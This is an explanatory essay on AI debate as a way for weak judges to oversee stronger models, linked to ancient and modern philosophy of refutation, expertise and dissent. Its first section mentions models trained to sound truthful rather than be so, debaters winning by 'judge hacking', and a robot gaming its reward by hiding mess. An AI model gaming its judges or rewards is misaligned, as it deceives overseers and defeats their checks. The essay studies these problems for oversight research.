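# Debate between AI systems as a way to expose errors: do critics need independence and a shared standard of truth?

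## How AI debate works and the two questions it raises

AI debate is a method for checking an AI system's work. The system gives an answer, a second system or another copy of the first argues against it, and a judge who could not have checked the answer alone decides between them. The judge may be a person or a less capable model. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train systems whose work people cannot easily evaluate.

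### The problem of oversight

Developers train language models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. This works as long as the raters can tell good work from bad. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, training produces models that sound truthful, whether or not they are.

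The name for this difficulty, scalable oversight, goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) and its example of a cleaning robot. The robot's owner wants an office that would please someone who spent hours inspecting it. Nobody has hours for every training example, so the robot learns from signals that are quicker to check, such as visible dirt on the floor, and a robot that hides the mess under the rug scores well on that signal. The overseer in this example lacks time. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem more broadly, as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. More time may not help in that case, because a person could spend a week on a proof in an unfamiliar field and still miss the bad step.

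Irving and colleagues ranked tasks by how hard they are to oversee. A person can demonstrate some tasks, and can recognise when others are done well without being able to perform them, such as a simulated robot's backflip. It is harder still to oversee a task when the answer has a flaw too subtle for a person to notice unaided. A system could learn to point out such flaws, but its objections may be flawed too, and so may the replies to them. In a debate, two systems take turns making these objections and replies, which puts the regress in a form that a person can follow.

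### The 2018 proposal

In the original game, two AI systems, the debaters, see the same question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and the judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. Irving and colleagues suggested telling the judge that the winner is the one "who said the most useful true thing". They expected to train the debaters by self-play, in which one model plays both sides of a game and learns from both, as programs had already done with Go. The debates take place during training, and afterwards the model can answer questions without debating.

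"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge's choice might depend on which of these statements came last, so the debate ends only when neither debater can add anything that would change the judge's mind. No one surveys the merits of both places. A debater who switches to Hawaii halfway through loses, because doing so concedes that Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska.

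This narrowness is deliberate. If both debaters are strong, each will choose the point most damaging to the other, so the judge can treat the one line of argument the debate follows as evidence about all the lines it leaves out. Theorems from the study of computation show that, under idealised assumptions, a limited judge can settle very hard questions this way. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) cautions that a winning strategy may exist even if no learning process can find it.

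The proposal rests on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say that whether this is true in a given setting is an empirical question. Debate rewards skilful lying unless the claim holds, in which case honesty is the best strategy because the opponent can win by refuting a lie.

### One debate, step by step

Suppose a model has written a short function and claims that it sorts every list of numbers into ascending order. The judge can run a program and read the output but cannot follow the code. The function takes the first number in the list as a reference. It puts the smaller numbers in one pile and the larger numbers in another, sorts each pile the same way, and joins the results with the reference number in between. The model has tried the function on 5, 3, 8, 1 and got 1, 3, 5, 8.

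A critic, a system whose task is to find faults in another system's answer, reads the code and notices that a second number equal to the reference goes into neither pile. It proposes the list 2, 1, 2 as a test. The judge runs the function on that list and gets back 1, 2, which is missing one of the 2s. The judge rules against the author, the critic receives the reward, and training makes the author a little less likely to write such a function again.

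The author claimed something about every list, so a single failure is enough to refute it. The judge also did not need to trust the critic. If the critic had named 4, 9, 7 instead, the function would have returned the right answer and the objection would have failed. Bowman (2023) relies on this kind of evidence in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on his research with debate. He argues that debaters who train to win need not start making things up if they must back their factual claims with something the judge can check, such as code the judge can run.

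The author could still reply that the output is in ascending order and that nothing requires a sorted list to keep its repeats. That reply fails only because programmers agree that sorting means returning the same items in order. The test run shows that the function drops repeats, but calling that a failure requires the agreed definition.

If the critic had found nothing, the judge would know little, because the function might have no fault or the critic might have overlooked repeats, as the author did.

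Two models might instead debate whether it is fair for a town to allocate places at a popular school by lottery rather than by distance. One model calls the policy fair because every child gets the same chance. The critic objects that a child who lives across the street may have to travel to the far side of town. The judge can check the map and the travel times, and the two models may agree on every figure, but no input like 2, 1, 2 can settle the dispute. One side measures fairness by equal chances and the other by the burdens on families, so the judge has to use her own measure to name a winner. Both sides could agree beforehand on a test, such as a limit of half an hour's travel for any child, but whoever disliked the outcome would then have a reason to attack the test.

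It is unclear whether debate should be used for value-laden questions. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a public summary of the proposal, lists them among the things still to test. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) exclude them from *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which sets out how debate training might support the claim that an AI research assistant is safe. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), however, studied training with an AI model as judge in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, and they count subjective value judgements among the tasks that most need this sort of oversight, because nobody has an answer key for them. The lack of an answer key also makes it hard to test decisively whether debate works on such questions.

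### Procedures that go by the name of debate

Researchers use "debate" for several procedures, and readers often mistake results about one for results about another. In a judged debate, AI systems argue before a judge, who alone decides which answer is right, whereas a group discussion has no judge.

| Procedure | Who speaks | Who decides | What a speaker tries to achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided judged debate | Two debaters with opposing answers | The judge | A verdict for its own answer |
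| Proposer and critic (also a judged debate) | An author with an answer, and a critic of it | The judge | For the author, acceptance; for the critic, rejection or, in some versions, agreement with its own assessment |
| Consultancy | One model, for one answer | The judge | Acceptance |
| Group discussion | Several models, each with an answer | The models, usually by vote | An improved common answer |

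Irving and colleagues let the debaters choose what to defend. Experimenters have more often assigned the answers, so one debater has to argue for a false one. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also tried an "open" version, in which one debater defends the answer it would have given anyway and the other opposes it.

The sorting example has the proposer–critic form, since only one system offers an answer. The critic's incentives matter in this form. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the critic is free to agree with the author, and both can win. In the 2026 training study by Kenton and colleagues, the critic's reward is whatever remains after the author's reward, so the critic gains only from doubt about the answer. A critic with that reward has a motive to object even to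 sound answers, so the judge learns little from the mere fact that it objects.

The usual baseline is consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer unopposed. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in consultancy. Michael and colleagues, who introduced the baseline, assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time to simulate the worst case of RLHF. This makes consultancy a weak baseline, as Kenton and colleagues conceded in 2024, and debate could beat it without being very effective. Fairer comparisons are open consultancy, where the consultant picks its own answer, and a judge working without help.

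The literature calls group discussion between models "multi-agent debate". In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), several copies of one model answer a question separately. Each copy then reads the other answers and revises its own, and the cycle repeats. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) describes a majority vote as a common way to end the process. Participants get no reward for exposing a fault. When discussion leads such a group into a mistake or out of one, the result is evidence about how models respond to one another's answers, but it doesn't show whether a weak judge would have learned something from a determined opponent.

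### Four kinds of independence

People who call for an independent critic may mean different things. The critic can have different information, because it has seen material the author lacked or has not seen the reasoning that led the author astray. It can be a different model, with different weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and perhaps different training data. It can have a different incentive, so that it gains when the author fails. Or it can tend to make different errors from the author.

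An engineer can set up a debate with separate information, separate models and opposed rewards, but has to measure whether the two systems make separate errors. The relevant measure is error correlation, the degree to which two systems fail on the same items more often than their separate error rates would predict. Suppose an author and a critic would each get 10 questions in 100 wrong. If their failures were unrelated, both would fail on about one question. If both fail on eight, a critic that catches only the mistakes it would not have made itself will miss eight of the author's ten.

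A critic can be independent in one way but not in others. A copy of the author that is rewarded for finding faults is independent only in its incentives, because it has the same weights, the same information and presumably the same gaps in its knowledge. The training set-up that Kenton and colleagues built in 2026 is close to this. One model plays both author and critic, with different prompts and opposed rewards, but neither role sees the other's private reasoning, so their information differs slightly. Such a copy might catch the sorting bug, since finding an input that breaks a function is a different task from writing the function. But if the author made the mistake because it considered only lists without repeats, the copy would probably do the same, and rewarding it for finding faults wouldn't show it where to look.

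Irving and colleagues wanted the debaters to be copies of the same model because a much stronger debater may be able to lie in ways the other cannot refute, and shared weights keep the two evenly matched. They also considered letting each debater read the other's internal activations, which would make deliberate lies easy to discover. That proposal intentionally gives up independence of information. OpenAI's summary is less strict and allows either the same AI or a separate one to point out the flaws.

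Conversely, the debaters can be different models with nothing to gain from each other's mistakes. Du and colleagues tried this in a group discussion between ChatGPT and Google's Bard.

An audience member at Bowman's talk asked why AI debate should not work more like peer review, in which authors believe their claims and reviewers need not argue for something they think false. Bowman replied that we can usually trust people to believe what they choose to argue for, but should not assume this of language models. He thought a criminal trial was a closer comparison, since everyone's motives there are somewhat suspect. This seems a sound argument for giving debaters opposed incentives, but it is not a reason to use a different model as the critic rather than a copy of the same one.

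### Four kinds of shared standard

A shared standard is whatever both sides and the judge accept as settling a dispute, such as common evidence. Irving and colleagues note that two debaters cannot usefully argue over whether a coin landed heads if nobody reveals the coin. Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about a story that the judge had not read, and let the debaters insert quotations that the judge could recognise as verbatim. The debaters could still disagree about what a quoted passage meant, but not about whether it was in the story.

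The shared standard can also be a set of rules of inference. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long. The dispute comes down to whether one statement about "free functors" follows from three others that both debaters accept. A judge with basic mathematical training can check that step without knowing what a free functor is.

A shared criterion of success is an agreement on what counts as getting it right, such as the definition of sorting or the scoring rules of Go. An amateur can use those rules to score a game even if they could not have found any of the moves.

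The weakest standard is a common judge, which requires the two sides to agree only on whose verdict is final. Every judged debate meets this standard by design, and the school lottery debate meets no stronger one once the travel times are settled. When a common judge is all the two sides share, a debater does best by saying whatever persuades that particular judge. If the judge has a systematic weakness, such as a preference for long answers, a debater can win by exploiting it instead of by being right, which is known as judge hacking. Buhl and colleagues therefore list "good human input" among their key assumptions, meaning that human judgements must reward correct answers reliably enough across the questions that people judge.

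Agreement on a standard does not guarantee that anyone can apply it. An obfuscated argument is a long argument with a flaw that neither debater can efficiently locate, even if both accept the rule that the flawed step breaks.

### What would count as an answer

Debate raises two questions. How independent must a critic be, and in what respect, to find errors the author missed? And what must the author, critic and judge share for debate to expose a hidden error?

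Experiments on independence have to vary one kind of independence at a time. An experimenter could give the same answers to a copy of the model that wrote them and to a different model, reward both by the same rule, and count the real faults each finds and the false alarms each raises. The two critics would have to be about equally capable, because otherwise a better score might reflect skill rather than independence. To test shared standards, the experimenter would keep the critic fixed and change the standard, for example by comparing the same disputes about code with and without the means to run it.

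A judge who rules correctly may have known the answer before the debate, so *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) records what judges believe before it starts. A correct verdict can also leave an error uncorrected. In the 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues, the judge rules only on the author's final answer, so a faulty derivation that reaches the right number passes. Bowman wants judges to stay at even odds when neither side has made a complete case, even if one side clearly argued better. Anyone tallying right and wrong verdicts would have to count such a judge separately from one who was fooled.

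All of these tests need someone who knows the truth. Bowman and colleagues use a design called sandwiching, which relies on tasks where a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Ordinary participants work with the model, and experts check the result only at the end. This design suits medicine or exam questions. Experts have no agreed answer on the school lottery, so an experiment can show that a debate changed people's minds but not that it corrected them. Any claim that it did has to rest on argument about what entitles a critic to call an opponent mistaken, which philosophers began to discuss in antiquity.

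## Refuting opponents from their own premises in ancient debate

A critic who shares none of an opponent's beliefs can still refute him, as long as the opponent will answer questions. The critic collects the opponent's statements and shows that they cannot all be true. Socrates often did this in Athens in the fifth century BC, and later philosophers in Greece and India worked out rules for it. They disagreed about how much the two sides must agree on and about what a refutation proves.

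### The Socratic elenchus

Socrates wrote nothing, so we know his method mainly from Plato's dialogues, in which he questions people with a reputation for wisdom. Scholars call the method the elenchus, from the Greek word for a test or refutation. *Socratic Method* (Benson, 2009) sets out its form. The answerer asserts a claim, p, often a definition of some virtue, and grants q and r in response to further questions. Socrates shows that q and r entail not-p, so the answerer has committed himself to three claims that cannot all be true. Benson counts 21 people in the dialogues whose wisdom Socrates examines. None turns out to be wise, and only seven come to accept that they are ignorant.

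Plato's *Gorgias* (in Lamb's 1925 translation) has a short example. Polus, a young teacher of rhetoric, thinks that suffering wrong is worse than doing it. Socrates thinks the reverse, and says that the only witness he needs is Polus.

Polus begins with the thesis (p) that suffering wrong is the greater evil. He also grants (q) that doing wrong is "fouler", or more shameful. He sees no conflict because he doesn't think being foul is the same as being evil. Socrates needs a premise to connect them, so he asks what makes fair things fair. They go through bodies, colours, sounds, laws and studies, and Polus agrees that each is fair because it is beneficial, pleasant or both. It follows (r) that foul things are foul because they are painful, evil or both. Polus compliments Socrates on the definition.

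Socrates then argues by elimination. If doing wrong is fouler than suffering it, it must be more painful, more evil or both. Polus denies that wrongdoers are in more pain than their victims, which rules out "more painful" and therefore "both". Doing wrong must then be the greater evil, which contradicts p. When Socrates asks whether anyone would choose the greater evil, Plato has Polus answer, "I think not, by this argument at least."

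Polus was right to hedge. Socrates first says that beautiful bodies please the people who look at them, but when he turns to wrongdoing he asks only whether the wrongdoer is in pain. Polus could have replied that wrongdoing is painful for other people to witness, which would make it fouler without making it worse for the wrongdoer. Gregory Vlastos raised this objection in "Was Polus Refuted?" (1967). The shared standard that the elenchus needs is a set of rules of inference, which protect an answerer only if he can tell when the questioner has broken them.

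The questioner doesn't have to believe the premises. In another dialogue, Socrates refutes Euthyphro using Euthyphro's claim that the gods quarrel with one another. Socrates doesn't accept this claim himself, as Brown points out in *Socratic Methods*.

### Vlastos's problem

Later in the conversation Socrates asks whether he has not proved his own statement true, and Plato has Polus reply, "Apparently." In "The Socratic Elenchus" (1983), Vlastos asked what entitles Socrates to say this. Socrates has shown that Polus's thesis is inconsistent with the premises Polus granted, but his argument gives no reason to believe those premises. Three claims can be true or false in eight combinations, and the refutation excludes only the one in which all three are true. Polus could keep his thesis and give up the definition of the fair.

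Socrates comes close to admitting this in Plato's *Protagoras* (Lamb's 1924 translation). Protagoras has said that wisdom and temperance are different things. He has also agreed that a thing has only one opposite, and that folly is the opposite of both. Socrates asks him which of these statements they should reject. Then, without arguing for the choice, Socrates concludes that wisdom and temperance are the same, though Protagoras could just as easily have decided that folly has two opposites.

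Vlastos's solution is to attribute to Socrates the strong assumption that anyone with a false moral belief also has true beliefs that entail its negation (quoted in Potter, 1993, *The Elenchus and Ineradicable Truth*). If so, anyone whose moral beliefs are consistent has only true ones. Vlastos thinks Socrates took his own moral beliefs to be consistent because they had survived years of argument. As Brown explains, Vlastos also holds that Socrates uses only premises he accepts himself. Those premises would then be true, and whatever contradicts them would be false.

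This reasoning is valid, but the assumption is very hard to believe. Vlastos's evidence that Socrates held it includes his warning to Callicles, another speaker in the *Gorgias*, that Callicles will disagree with himself all his life unless he can refute Socrates. The warning shows that Socrates was confident but gives us no reason to share his confidence. Potter imagines someone who has a false belief and only one true belief that contradicts it. When he notices the conflict, he may give up the true one. His beliefs are then consistent even though one of them is false, which the assumption says cannot happen. Potter also objects that Socrates could have learned that his own beliefs were consistent only by using the elenchus, so he could not have relied on their consistency when he began. A belief may also survive many arguments because the arguments were weak.

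### Saying only what you believe

Socrates usually insists that the answerer say what he really thinks. When Protagoras offers to grant a point for the sake of argument, Socrates refuses. Davidson, in *Plato's Philosopher*, finds this surprising, since anyone can show that statements are inconsistent whether or not somebody believes them. The rule makes more sense on Vlastos's account, in which the answerer already holds the true beliefs that expose his false one, because insincere answers would not reveal them.

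Benson draws the opposite conclusion from the same rule. On his reading, Socrates requires only that the answerer believe the premises. Socrates may be unsure whether an unskilled diver who goes down a well is braver than a skilled one, but he will use that premise if Laches, the general he is questioning, believes it. He requires the answerer to believe the original thesis too, so the argument is no more a reason to reject the thesis than to reject a premise. A single refutation shows that the answerer's beliefs conflict, but not which of them is false. Because Socrates also thinks that someone who knows a subject has consistent beliefs about it, he can conclude that the answerer lacks the knowledge he claimed.

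Before their argument begins, Socrates tells Polus that Polus already believes doing wrong is worse than suffering it. Polus flatly denies this. According to Benson, Socrates thinks a person believes anything that follows from the beliefs they acknowledge. On this view, everyone has an infinite number of beliefs, most of which they would never recognise. But Socrates uses these hidden beliefs as premises only after he has led the answerer to see them.

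Socrates also doesn't always enforce the rule. Later in the *Protagoras*, Protagoras says he would be ashamed to hold a certain popular opinion, but Socrates agrees to examine it as long as Protagoras gives the answers. Brown thinks Benson can accommodate such cases, since Socrates may already have exposed the answerer's inconsistency by then.

Brown thinks a more serious difficulty for Benson is that Socrates sometimes says he is looking for the truth. If his refutations have nothing to do with truth, it is hard to say how he differs from Euthydemus and Dionysodorus, two performers in Plato who refute people for sport. Benson replies that the performers rely on verbal contradictions, whereas Socrates looks for contradictions in people's beliefs. This distinguishes them but doesn't explain how finding contradictions leads to truth.

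A more promising answer draws on many conversations. Brown reports that several scholars, including Terence Irwin, credit Socrates with evidence that builds up over time. If everyone who denies that doing wrong is worse than suffering it ends up in contradiction, and Socrates never does, he has some reason to think he is right. This modest claim seems defensible, but its strength depends on how independent the answerers' errors are. If they all share a false premise, the same true belief would be rejected every time, however many people Socrates questioned. Potter calls this improbable, on the grounds that somebody can always be found to disagree with any given belief. Socrates would still have to meet that person, though.

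### Aristotle and reputable opinions

In the *Topics*, a manual for debates of this kind written in the fourth century BC, Aristotle promises a way to reason about any problem "from opinions that are generally accepted" (*endoxa*), meaning views held by everyone, by most people or by the wise. A questioner asks yes-or-no questions, the answerer grants or refuses each premise, and the questioner tries to derive a conclusion from what the answerer has granted. According to *The Nature And Purpose Of Dialectic* (2010), the conclusion may establish a thesis as well as refute one. Aristotle also allows answerers to defend the opinions of others, such as Heraclitus, without sharing them, much as many experiments with AI debate assign each debater a side.

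Premises that nearly everyone accepts partly solve Vlastos's problem. If a thesis conflicts with such premises, an audience has a reason to doubt the thesis before doubting them. The answerer's belief alone, which is all that Socrates requires on Benson's reading, gives the audience no such reason.

But a reputable opinion may be false. Aristotle reserves the name "demonstration" for reasoning from premises that are true and primary, but he doesn't require such premises in debate. According to *The Dialectical Syllogism in Aristotle's Topics*, he excludes certain premises because they are paradoxical, without considering whether they are false, and says that debaters sometimes have to use false ones. His reason is that the questioner has to attack the answerer's thesis even if it is true. Since true premises never validly entail a falsehood, an attack on a true thesis needs at least one false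 premise.

Suppose an answerer in Aristotle's Athens maintains that the Earth moves. The questioner asks whether a moving body leaves behind anything not attached to it, and the answerer says yes. The questioner then asks whether a stone thrown straight up comes down where it started, and the answerer says yes again. The questioner concludes that the Earth must be at rest, because a moving Earth would have left the stone behind. The argument is valid, and most Athenians would have accepted both premises. The answerer loses because both sides share a mistake about motion that nobody in the audience is in a position to notice.

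Common opinions can lead to conclusions that few people accept. Vlastos doubted that Socrates could have reached such unpopular conclusions without some unpopular premises. But Socrates remarks to Polus that most people agree that doing wrong is more shameful than suffering it, and he argues from there to a conclusion that Polus insists nobody believes. Few people work out what their opinions jointly imply, so critics can surprise them without adding premises of their own, provided that each step is sound.

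Aristotle saw dialectic as more than a contest. George's *Dialectic and Proof in Topics 1.2* lists the uses Aristotle gives for it: training, ordinary conversation, and the philosophical sciences, where raising difficulties on both sides of a question makes it easier to see what is true. He also lists discussing the first principles of each science. Raising difficulties on both sides does not require a critic with different information or beliefs, since one person could do it alone. Aristotle also saw how easily the method goes wrong. *The Aristotelian elenchus* explains that his *Sophistical Refutations* catalogues arguments that only appear to refute, so that debaters can recognise them.

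### The sceptics and the criterion of truth

The ancient sceptics argued from premises they did not intend to defend. Arcesilaus, who led Plato's Academy in the third century BC, used the Stoics' own doctrines against them. The Stoics said that a wise person assents only to impressions that could not be false. Arcesilaus argued that for any true impression there could be a false one exactly like it, as when someone mistakes one twin for the other. If he was right, the Stoics' wise person should never assent to anything. Arcesilaus could make this argument without believing in the Stoic ideal of wisdom. The Stoics replied that no two impressions are exactly alike.

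Carneades, a later head of the Academy, is said to have spoken in Rome in favour of justice one day in 155 BC and against it the next. Sextus Empiricus, a physician of the second or third century AD, developed this practice into a general account of scepticism in his *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*. The sceptic opposes arguments to each other until they seem equally strong, and then suspends judgement. The sceptic does not have to believe either argument.

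Sextus also asked how anyone could settle a dispute over the criterion of truth, meaning whatever we use to tell true from false. Some philosophers relied on the senses and others on reason. Deciding between them requires a criterion that both sides accept, but we can't have one until we have decided between them, so the reasoning is circular. If we test a proposed criterion by a second one, the second needs support too, and so on without end. If we assume a criterion without argument, our opponents can do the same with a different one.

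If one doctor judges treatments by the record of past cases and another trusts a theory about the hidden causes of disease, each has a principled reason to discount whatever the other offers as proof. The first may point out that the theorist's patients die more often, but the theorist can answer that nobody can interpret such a record without knowing what causes the disease.

Sextus's argument is powerful against people who disagree this deeply, but it has less force in everyday disputes. Two people who disagree about whether a shop is open can try the door, even if neither has a philosophical defence of eyesight. The argument shows that a debate cannot supply a common standard to people who lack one, but it doesn't rule out using a standard they already share.

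Sextus may rely on a criterion of truth himself, since he expects his readers to follow his reasoning. He compares sceptical arguments to purgative drugs, which leave the body along with whatever they expel. He needs his opponents to accept the rules of inference, but he doesn't have to endorse those rules himself.

### Bhaviveka and Candrakirti

Indian Buddhist philosophers of the Madhyamaka school disputed whether this way of arguing is legitimate. The school's founder, Nagarjuna, taught that nothing exists by its own nature. He argued that things do not arise from themselves, from something else, from both or from no cause at all. The first denial targeted the Samkhya school, which held that an effect already exists in its cause, as curds do in milk.

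Buddhapalita, a commentator of about 500 AD, defended this denial by drawing absurd consequences from the Samkhya view. He argued that a thing that already exists has no need to arise, and that if existing things arise anyway, they will go on arising for ever.

Bhaviveka, writing in the sixth century, thought Buddhapalita's argument inadequate. Indian logicians expected a proof to give a reason and an example, and to use terms both parties accepted. Buddhapalita had not met these requirements. Bhaviveka also complained that rejecting the idea that things arise from themselves because this would be pointless seems to imply that they arise from something else for some purpose, which Nagarjuna had also denied. He therefore offered his own proof: ultimately, the eyes and other senses do not arise from themselves, because they already exist, like consciousness. He chose consciousness as his example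 because the Samkhya philosophers agreed that it exists without ever having arisen.

In the seventh century, Candrakirti defended Buddhapalita in a commentary called *Clear Words*. He argued that a follower of Nagarjuna has no thesis of his own about how things arise, and so does not have to prove one. Any further implications of the absurd consequence are a problem for the person whose view led to it. He also denied that the two sides had any terms in common. The Samkhya philosopher takes the eye to be ultimately real and the Madhyamaka philosopher does not, so a proof about "the eye" has no subject that both accept. Candrakirti thought it was enough for the opponent to accept each step. He observed that people sometimes lose lawsuits because of a witness whom both sides trust and sometimes because of their own words, but never on the other party's word alone.

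Tibetan scholars later treated the two men as founders of rival schools, and interpreters still argue about how much they disagreed. On the narrow question of refutation, Candrakirti seems to be right. An opponent who accepts every step to an absurd conclusion has a problem with his own view, whatever the critic believes. But Bhaviveka's demand makes sense if the critic also wants to convince someone else. A bystander who hears only the absurd consequences learns that the Samkhya philosopher's views are inconsistent, but she needs premises she accepts herself to learn anything about how things arise.

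### Inconsistency and falsehood

Suppose a man tells the police that he spent the evening at home, heated some soup and went to bed at ten. His story is entirely false but consistent. As long as he kept it straight, neither Socrates nor Candrakirti could find a contradiction by questioning him. An Aristotelian questioner could compare the story with what people generally believe, but it would fit, and common opinion would count against a true account of some bizarre accident. A sceptic could construct an equally plausible story in which the man went out, which might be a reason to suspend judgement but not to convict him.

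The police need evidence from outside the suspect's story, such as a neighbour who saw him across town, and they have to trust the neighbour more than they trust him. Without such evidence, removing contradictions may not help. Davidson observes that some of our beliefs are almost certainly false and we don't know which, so making them consistent may reduce our knowledge as easily as increase it.

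In AI debate, too, a critic can refute a model from the model's own statements without sharing any beliefs with it. If a model writes that a bridge can safely carry 40-tonne lorries and, several pages later, that it would collapse under anything over 30 tonnes, a critic can quote both passages without knowing any engineering. The judge then knows that the report contains a mistake, but if she can't tell which statement to give up, all she can reasonably do is refuse to approve the report. Scalable oversight requires judges to oversee models more capable than they are. Socrates objects to a similar arrangement in the *Protagoras* when the company suggests an umpire for the discussion, saying that it would be wrong for an inferior to oversee his superiors.

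If the model had given the same wrong figure of 40 tonnes throughout, the critic would have needed a fact or an argument that the model had not supplied. John Stuart Mill thought that people present such facts and arguments properly only when they believe the case they are making.

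## Modern philosophical arguments about independent critics and common standards

Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), bases his defence of free discussion on the fact that everyone makes mistakes. He argues that we have good reason to trust an opinion only if its opponents have had every chance to refute it and have failed. He wants students to hear the case against a doctrine from people who believe it and will do their utmost to defend it, because teachers would put it in their own words and attach their own refutations. Committed opponents are likely to know arguments that the teachers would leave out. They also make a listener feel how strong the objections are, which a teacher who is about to dismiss them rarely does.

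Mill preferred sincere critics but did not always require them. If a truth had no living opponents, he wanted people to imagine some and give them the best arguments a skilful devil's advocate could find. The phrase comes from the Catholic Church, which appointed an official to argue against each proposed saint. Mill thought mathematics needed no such critics because all the argument is on one side. That seems too optimistic, since mathematicians find mistakes in one another's proofs.

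### Sincere and assigned dissent

Psychologists have compared sincere critics with assigned ones. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which each participant favoured a low award in a compensation case. Participants believed they were exchanging arguments with three other people, but the experimenters had written all the arguments in advance. Two of the others agreed with the participant. In some sessions the third, person B, favoured a high award. Some participants believed this was B's real opinion, while others believed the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B's arguments were identical in both cases. Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts, and the researchers separated the participants' own ideas from paraphrases of what they had read.

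Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, report that in an earlier comparison of the two, the devil's advocate mainly prompted people to think of more support for what they already believed. Their new experiment tested whether it matters what the group knows about the advocate's real opinion. Some groups knew that the advocate privately agreed with the position he had to defend, some knew that he disagreed with it, and some did not know what he thought. Others faced an authentic dissenter. The researchers measured the quantity and quality of people's solutions, and the authentic dissenter did better than all three kinds of devil's advocate.

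Belief alone cannot explain this result, because one of the advocates believed his case and still had less effect. Being assigned the role seems to have reduced his effect. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Charlan Nemeth explains this by saying that real disagreement stimulates our thinking, but we cannot properly argue with somebody who is pretending.

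The findings support Mill on how listeners respond to a sincere opponent. They don't test his other reason for wanting one, that believers know better arguments, because the experiment held the arguments fixed and so couldn't show who would have found better ones. Nemeth and colleagues also didn't measure whether dissent exposed a false claim. A judge needs the particular fact that shows an answer is wrong, whereas a group looking for solutions benefits from any new idea.

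In AI debate, a judge who knows that the experimenters assigned the positions might think a debater is objecting only because it was told to. This matters little when she can run a test, as in the sorting example. She can't in the school lottery debate, so she may reasonably care whether anyone holds the view she is hearing, and it is hard to establish whether a language model does. Mill offers some encouragement, since he expected open argument to do little for committed partisans but more for calmer bystanders, who are in roughly the judge's position.

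### Experts who repeat one another

A second opinion can also be sincere but add nothing to the first. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a novice who has to choose between experts without becoming one. Counting the experts on each side may mislead the novice, because some of them may be like the followers of a guru, who believe whatever he believes.

Suppose a mechanic passes 80 per cent of sound cars and 20 per cent of unsound ones. He is four times as likely to pass a sound car, so his approval raises a buyer's confidence from 50 per cent to 80. What a second mechanic's approval adds depends on this ratio:

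P(second approves, given that the first approves and the car is sound) ÷ P(second approves, given that the first approves and the car is unsound)

If the second mechanic signs whatever the first has signed, both probabilities are 1, the ratio is 1, and the buyer should stay at 80 per cent. The buyer should also stay at 80 per cent if the second mechanic signs nine reports in ten regardless of the car's condition. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Approval from a second mechanic who was as accurate as the first, and whose mistakes were unrelated, would raise the buyer's confidence to about 94 per cent. A mechanic who reads the first report and then looks under the car might approve 90 per cent of the correct reports and 60 per cent of the mistaken ones. His approval would raise the buyer's confidence to about 86 per cent.

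For Goldman, what matters is how independent the experts' errors are, which is a matter of degree. This does not require the experts to have separate information. An expert can start from a colleague's reasons, think of objections the colleague never considered, and agree only after finding that they fail, and his agreement counts because he might have disagreed.

David Coady replied in "When Experts Disagree" (2006) that even a guru's follower may add some evidence, since he may have had good reasons for choosing that guru over others. Jennifer Lackey argued in "Disagreement and Belief Dependence" (2013) that people who rely on someone else's opinion can still watch for signs that it is mistaken. Both points seem right, but the calculation still holds. Followers who choose or monitor their guru well are less likely to agree with a false opinion than with a true one, which is what the ratio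 measures. A copy of a language model did not choose the original for its reliability, and it may overlook the same warning signs as the original.

Experts can also lose their independence by talking to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002) summarises Kevin Zollman's mathematical models of scientists who share results. When every scientist hears from every other, the community sometimes settles on the wrong theory before anyone has tested the alternative enough. Scientists who hear from only two neighbours take longer but are more likely to settle on the right theory. Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner later found that this advantage almost disappears in larger communities, or when one theory is much better than the other.

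Goldman's calculation applies to agreement. A judge can use it to work out how much to conclude when a critic approves an answer, or looks for faults and reports none. A critic who can prove an objection needs no credentials, but independence still affects whether the critic finds it.

Novices can also watch the experts argue. Goldman thinks that if one expert rebuts every point her opponent makes, while her own points go unanswered, a novice has some reason to think she knows more, even if he can't assess a single rebuttal. Goldman adds that a fluent speaker may only be well rehearsed. The novice infers expertise from performance, and truth from expertise. This fails when the debaters are copies of one model, because they have the same expertise. If one of them argues better, the judge has to assume instead that true answers are easier to defend, which is the central claim of AI debate.

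An expert's interests also matter. Goldman cites a comparison of cancer drug studies in which 38 per cent of those with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. But he thinks the best evidence may be a record of past success, because a novice can often check a prediction that he could not have made himself. For example, few people can calculate when an eclipse will next be visible from Santa Fe, but anyone there on the predicted day can see whether it happens.

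### Popper and Feyerabend on distant critics

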